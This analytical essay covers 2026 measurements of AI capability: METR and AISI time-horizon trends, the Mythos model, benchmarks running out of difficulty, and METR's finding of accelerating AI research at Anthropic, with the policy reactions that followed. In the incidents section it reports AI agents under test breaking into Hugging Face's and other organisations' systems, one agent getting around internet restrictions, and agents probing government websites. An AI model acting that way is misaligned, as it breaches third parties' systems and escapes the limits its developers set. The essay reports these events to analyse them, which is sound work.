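In May METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, added Mythos to its chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put Mythos's time horizon at at least 16 hours. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, described social media as overwhelmed with panic. Even Peter Wildeford, whom Marcus considers a sober forecaster, worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart.

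Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected that the chart covered only software tasks and that succeeding half the time was a low bar. He compared those who extended the curve indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college. He also noted that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the writer Ramez Naam's graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests.

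AISI reached a different result for cybersecurity in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also published in May. It used a set of self-contained exercises and estimated how long each would take an expert, timing people on over a third of them. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, those rates multiply the length of task by very different amounts:

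2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of an even faster trend. The February estimate had been internal, so the public learned of that trend only after the two models had exceeded it.

| Measure | What it covers | Mythos compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
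| Epoch Capabilities Index | many kinds of test, combined | close to it, according to Marcus |
| METR's time horizon, at 80% success | software tasks | slightly above: including Mythos shortens AISI's estimate of the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4 |
| AISI's time horizon, at 80% success | cybersecurity exercises | well above |

These results are compatible because a broad index combines many abilities, so an unusually large gain in one may hardly affect the total. The cybersecurity measure matters more to people who protect a bank's or hospital's computers, and they would have been wrong to feel reassured by a general index that stayed on trend.

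Marcus's objection to the 50 per cent bar is weaker against AISI's findings. AISI required 80 per cent, and Mythos completed all six of its longest exercises on every attempt. AISI's November estimate was also the same, 8 months, at both 50 and 80 per cent. A higher bar shortens the tasks a model is credited with managing, but it need not change how fast their length grows. Marcus's objection that such tasks are narrow is stronger. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and it said its results did not show how models would do against real, defended systems.

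The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* argued that a commentator had mostly repeated Anthropic's claims about Mythos, and that readers should treat a company's release documents as advertising. That is reasonable advice, but AISI's results came from its own tests.

People whose job was to follow the trend were surprised too. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in an email quoted on longform.social that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later said that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of its lead over competitors.

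### Tests that run out of difficulty

Mythos also showed that AI measures can fail just when people most want to use them. Testers estimate a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. If the model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, that length lies somewhere beyond the range tested. METR therefore called its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

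A perfect score in chess gives no finite rating for a similar reason. But a chess organiser can look for stronger opponents, whereas AI testers have to invent longer tasks and find experts to do them for comparison. AISI had only six exercises of eight hours or more, with few timed human attempts at them. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and without that limit success rates were too high for it to calculate a time horizon. In other tests it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that models would probably still improve with more.

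By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Longer tests would not produce a single agreed scale like the Elo rating. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that every available number measures something related to general ability but not identical to it. A small increase in a test score can represent a large gain in ability, or the reverse. As with IQ, the size of the Epoch index's units depends on the assumptions of its statistical model.

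Elo ratings have a definite meaning only for winning contests. In the post's example, a competitor's chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50 per cent to 73 and then 88. Those are two equal steps of about 174 points on the Elo scale, but they don't show that the competitor's mathematical ability grew by equal amounts. This hardly mattered for Deep Blue, which only had to win at chess, but people want to know what general AI can do in the world.

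### Incidents and stated reasons

In 2026 AI companies and governments acted more often than in earlier years. The reasons they gave for each action, even if incomplete or self-serving, are better evidence of why they acted than whatever happened just before it.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training.

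OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, covering training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites during the summer. Both reports attribute the pause to an incident, though not the same one, and neither describes OpenAI as reacting to a trend line.

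Amodei's reasons were different. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to slow down. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. That is a concern about a trend, although the year's hacking incidents may have affected when he wrote or how readily others agreed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* presents the essay as a response to those incidents.

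President Trump opposed the call to slow down, but on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. It did not commit the companies to a slower pace.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that "everything is happening faster" and proposing laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

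Outsiders cannot check the delay because, as the blog Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. The blog's writer still accepts that the company postponed something, because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

There were also commercial reasons to be suspicious of the companies' warnings. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* had asked in September what the companies stood to gain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the November essay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported, although index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless of the essay. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture,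 meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The plan included making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

### A measurement that caused alarm

The clearest case of a measurement causing alarm came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident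 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the measured pace had only doubled. The staff may have overestimated the benefit, or other parts of the work may not have sped up as much. METR considered such self-reports hard to interpret.

Much of the acceleration was invisible from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer worked once Anthropic's unreleased models were included. IBM's secrecy before the 1997 match had hidden the strength of one machine, whereas private work in this case hid a change in the trend.

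METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the details could help others speed up too.

Anthropic had also set in advance a threshold for treating the acceleration as serious, rather like the fire alarms that Grace said people could build. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason.

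As progress approached that level, people disagreed about whether it had been reached. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same document, quoted by Brinsa, was worded less certainly, and METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

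METR's estimated range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so the estimate could not show whether the true value was above or below 2. The six games of 1997 left a similar doubt about whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. Choosing a threshold in advance leaves less room for argument, but it doesn't help much if the measurement is too imprecise to show which side a company is on.

But two weeks after the report came out, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it had sparked new fears of recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI could build a more powerful successor without human help. On 18 November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state be able to cap such development and order emergency shutdowns. Members of Congress outlined new bills the next day. These proposals came soon after METR's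 findings, but much of the work on them had presumably begun earlier. The Business Times gave other reasons to think legislation had become more likely, including Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public worry about security and the economy.

The statistician Nate Silver predicted, with only medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would rapidly change which policies people were willing to consider.

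### Forecasts behind the benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The median forecast in the 1989 Edmonton survey was also too late, but it missed the 1997 match by only about three years.

People close to the evidence have made the same kind of error. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

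By November 2026, Paul Christiano, who made the fullest case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Hashim and colleagues quote him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth. He had earlier claimed that weaker systems would disrupt the world before the most powerful ones arrived, and that could still be true if the transition feels abrupt.

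The survey finding depends on benchmarks, however, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show that it handles much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete in its own research with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than predicted by either an extension of METR's chart or the forecast scenario *AI 2027*. Experts could therefore be too cautious in predicting test scores but roughly right about practical work. Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so it does not test the acceleration that METR measured at that company.
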